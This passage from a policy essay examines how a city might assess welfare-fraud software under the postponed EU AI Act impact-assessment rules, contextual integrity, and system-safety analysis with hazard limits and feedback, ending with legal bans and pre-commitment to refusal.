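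This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in the AI Omnibus amendments, published on 24 July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the part of the Act that contains Article 27, for uses such as welfare and hiring. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the amendments, with 174 abstentions, and explains the delay as allowing time to prepare standards and support first.

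*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other campaign groups, warns that systems already on the market before the new date may avoid the full high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them. For public authorities, the relevant date is 2 August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell before the new date.

The six parts also leave out the question that mattered most in the example of the letter. They don't require the city to show that it needs the software or has considered alternatives, and they don't require it to stop, however high the risk. The city could list eviction as a possible harm, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead, unless a regulator or court intervened.

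EU data protection law requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. Under the amended Article 27, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, the city may refer to that assessment or copy parts of it. EDRi fears that organisations will use this as a shortcut, because in practice most data protection assessments concentrate on data security, and some harms have little to do with personal data. The worry is reasonable, but a data protection assessment done properly would cover the question of necessity that Article 27 omits.

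Interviews by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) suggest that few organisations are ready to do either assessment well. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews in five countries with experts and with people who develop, sell or use AI in areas such as policing, asylum and public benefits. None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm, though overseers can also be biased or trust the software too much.

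The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the guidance was ready, so they are a baseline, not a test of Article 27. They also revealed a problem that better assessments won't solve. Developers can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if they judge that it only performs a minor task, such as preparatory work, but interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's language to help work out where she comes from. A developer might call this preparation, but an uncorrected mistake could lead to her being refused asylum. Developers still have to register such exemptions, but EDRi points out that they no longer have to publish their reasons.

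FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight with enough money and expertise. Researchers could test whether the assessments themselves help by comparing new welfare systems, which will need an assessment from December 2027, with older systems that have until 2030 to get one. They would count how many systems each group of authorities changed or abandoned, and measure how quickly people who had wrongly lost benefits got them back. The comparison would be imperfect because the systems that vendors rush out before the deadline may be worse to begin with.

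### Respecting the setting

Some wrongs are hard to describe as the violation of a specific right. Suppose a tenant misses an appointment because of depression and gives the benefits office a letter from her doctor. She expects a caseworker to read it and excuse her. Instead, the office's new software sends it to fraud investigators, because people who miss appointments are overpaid more often. Nobody stole the letter, and it never left the city's computers.

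Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what has gone wrong. She argues that every social setting has norms about what information people share, with whom and on what terms. Patients tell doctors things they wouldn't tell an employer, and medicine would work badly if they stopped. A technology that breaks such norms may still be justified, but its users must show that the new practice serves the setting's own purposes better. The city might be able to justify passing the letter to a team that helps tenants avoid eviction, but passing it to fraud investigators would be much harder to justify.

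Mussgnug extends the theory from information to professional standards in general. For example, economists who measure poverty are expected to test their measurements, explain their choices and consult the people concerned. Developers who estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data often skip these steps. Studies he cites found that such estimates could miss short-term changes in people's livelihoods and understate extreme poverty, so aid might not reach the people who need it most. A village that loses aid also can't contest an estimate that nobody can explain.

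This neglect is part of why he objects to treating AI as a new area of ethics. Ethicists who treat it that way focus on inventing principles for AI, and developers come to see a field's existing rules as optional until someone has translated them for AI. For example, the rules of benefits administration on evidence and hearings already bind a developer of benefits software, but if she thinks she works in a separate field called AI, she may wait for someone to write an AI principle about hearings.

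Mussgnug applies this criticism even to work he admires, including Jacobs and Wallach's call for AI developers to borrow the social sciences' standards of measurement. He agrees that developers should follow these standards but objects to calling this borrowing, because software that measures poverty is already subject to the standards of poverty measurement. He also criticises the EU's AI Act for setting new rules across all sectors. That objection is only partly fair, because the Act decides which systems are high-risk largely by where people use them.

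His examples are good evidence that developers ignore established norms, but weaker evidence that AI ethics encourages them to. A company that sells users' disclosures to marketers has a financial motive to do so, whatever ethicists write. Researchers could investigate the effect of AI ethics by giving some developers a list of AI principles and others the benefits office's own rules, and seeing which group objects to the use of the doctor's letter.

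Established norms may be unjust. Welfare offices, for example, have long treated claimants with suspicion, and investigators in Amsterdam could visit applicants' homes unannounced. Mussgnug accepts that some norms rest on racism, sexism or colonial history, and that AI may be an opportunity to change them. He asks only for a presumption in favour of established norms, so that anyone who wants to break one must first explain what is wrong with it.

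This is a good answer to people who worry that the theory would block reform, but it doesn't deal with software that faithfully follows an unjust norm. If caseworkers have always investigated single mothers more than other claimants, a model that does the same breaks no norm, so the theory gives nobody a reason to raise a concern. Someone could still condemn the practice by asking Nissenbaum's question about the setting's purposes, but people disagree about the purpose of a benefits office. Some think it exists mainly to get money to people in need, and others are more concerned with keeping money from people who aren't entitled to it.

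To apply the theory, the city would list the norms its software breaks and look for evidence that breaking each one serves tenants better. If the city found no such evidence and could not redesign the software, it should not use the software. If tenants stopped handing in doctors' letters after deployment, that would be one sign of failure. To check for this, the city could introduce the software in randomly chosen districts and compare the number of letters there with the number elsewhere. Fewer letters in the chosen districts would show that the software had damaged trust in the office, even if every flag was correct.

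### Safety as a property of the whole system

In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, probably because the spacecraft's legs jolted as they unfolded. The sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, sensors and software had each worked much as their designers intended.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that many accidents happen this way. She holds that safety arises from interactions among people, organisations and technology, so engineers can't establish it by testing each part separately. Rismani and colleagues explain that, in her approach, a hazard is a condition that has moved past a safety limit, the edge of its expected range, and could lead to harm. Feedback is information about how close the system is to the limit, which people need in order to act in time.

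For the city's software, the analysis might look like this:

| Stage | Hazard | Safety limit | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Income records are out of date | No flag relies on a record more than 30 days old | Staff compare 100 records a month with payslips |
| Software | It flags more households than staff can check | 20 flags a week | Weekly counts of flags and unchecked cases |
| Caseworker | Caseworkers approve flags without reading the file | They spot at least nine in ten wrong flags planted as a test | Monthly test results |
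| Payment | A household goes without rent money while it waits for a check | Two weeks | The length of each household's wait |
| Appeal | A household can't correct a mistake before it falls into debt | A decision within two weeks | Time taken, and rechecks of cases nobody appealed |

Suppose the city stops a household's payments until a caseworker has checked the flag. Staff can check 20 flags a week, and at first the software produces 20. Then rents rise, more households' records look unusual, and the software produces 30 a week. The backlog grows by ten a week. After four weeks, 40 households are waiting, and a newly flagged household waits two weeks, which is the limit. After eight weeks, the wait is four weeks, and some tenants have missed a month's rent.

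No part of the system has failed. The flags are right as often as before, the caseworkers are careful and the payments office is following its rules. If the extra flags are spread across groups in the same proportions as the old ones, the gaps in metrics such as the false discovery rate needn't change either. A manager who saw the weekly counts could prevent the harm by reducing the number of flags or by paying people while they wait.

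Poor feedback can make a failing system look successful. Suppose the office orders 400 households to repay money. Some tenants may not appeal a wrong order because they moved before the letter arrived or didn't understand it. If only eight households appeal, the manager might wrongly conclude that 98% of the orders were right. If staff recheck 100 of the cases nobody appealed and find that 25 were wrong, the office has probably made about 100 mistakes in all. New York's reliance on complaints to enforce its hiring law had the same weakness.

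### Whether injustice can be a hazard

Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about what counts as an injustice. Suppose a council's software wrongly flags single parents 1.3 times as often as other tenants. One councillor thinks any gap is unjust, while another accepts this one because single parents' incomes change more often and are harder to predict. Engineers can measure the gap, but they can't tell the council how large a gap to allow.

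Aviation regulators face a similar problem, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values. The city can start with hazards that almost everyone recognises, such as a family losing its rent money over an overpayment that never happened. For disputed cases, the elected council could vote on a limit, publish its reasons and set a date to reconsider. The vote wouldn't prove that the limit was just, but tenants would know what the limit was and whom to hold responsible.

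The definition of harm is one of two more serious difficulties. Rismani and colleagues use a definition based on people's "adverse lived experiences" of a system. A tenant who never learns that she was entitled to more money has no bad experience to report, while a landlord who loses benefits he obtained by fraud has one. An analyst needs a theory of justice to decide which of them the city has wronged.

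The other is that hazards are departures from what people expect, whereas structural injustice is often how things normally work. The shortage of cheap flats that left Sandy facing homelessness was not a departure from what people expected. An analyst could set a limit on the number of families who can't afford a deposit, but a limit is useful only if someone has the power to act when the system passes it, and the benefits office can't build housing. System safety is therefore better suited to injustices that an institution causes or can correct.

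Rismani and colleagues cite work suggesting that these methods help developers find possible sources of social harm, but finding more hazards does not necessarily reduce harm. A city could test whether the approach does so by introducing the limits and feedback at randomly chosen benefits offices, then counting the weeks of rent money that each office in the city wrongly withheld. The approach would succeed if the chosen offices wrongly withheld less than the others without missing many more overpayments.

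The method clearly rules out a system when the institution can't keep a hazard within its limit. The city should not use the software if the software is useful only when it produces 30 flags a week, the city can't afford more caseworkers, and the law requires the city to stop payments during checks. The city can reach this conclusion before it buys anything.

### Deciding not to deploy

An analysis that concludes an AI system should be refused changes nothing unless someone has the authority to refuse it. A legal ban is the firmest way to provide that authority. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, no matter how accurate or well supervised the system is. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026.

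There is little evidence yet on how well the bans work. The European Commission reviewed them in May 2026 and concluded that it was too early to say, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. EDRi says that companies can still export systems that are illegal to use in the EU, so a ban may move some of the harm elsewhere.

ARTICLE 19's *UN: Human Rights Council Session 53 concludes in Geneva* (2023) urges states and companies to ban technologies that nobody can operate in line with human rights law. Few technologies fail that test everywhere, so most decisions will depend on the particular case. For example, software that searches bank accounts might pass in a city where tenants agree to the search to claim money they are owed, but fail in a city that uses it to look for fraud.

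The city can make refusal a real possibility by deciding, before it signs a contract, what result would lead it to stop, as Amsterdam did before the Smart Check pilot. It should also judge the letter by the same standards. If it sends the letter instead of using the software, some tenants won't understand the form and others won't reply. The city would need to know how many of them lost their benefits and how many got them back on appeal.
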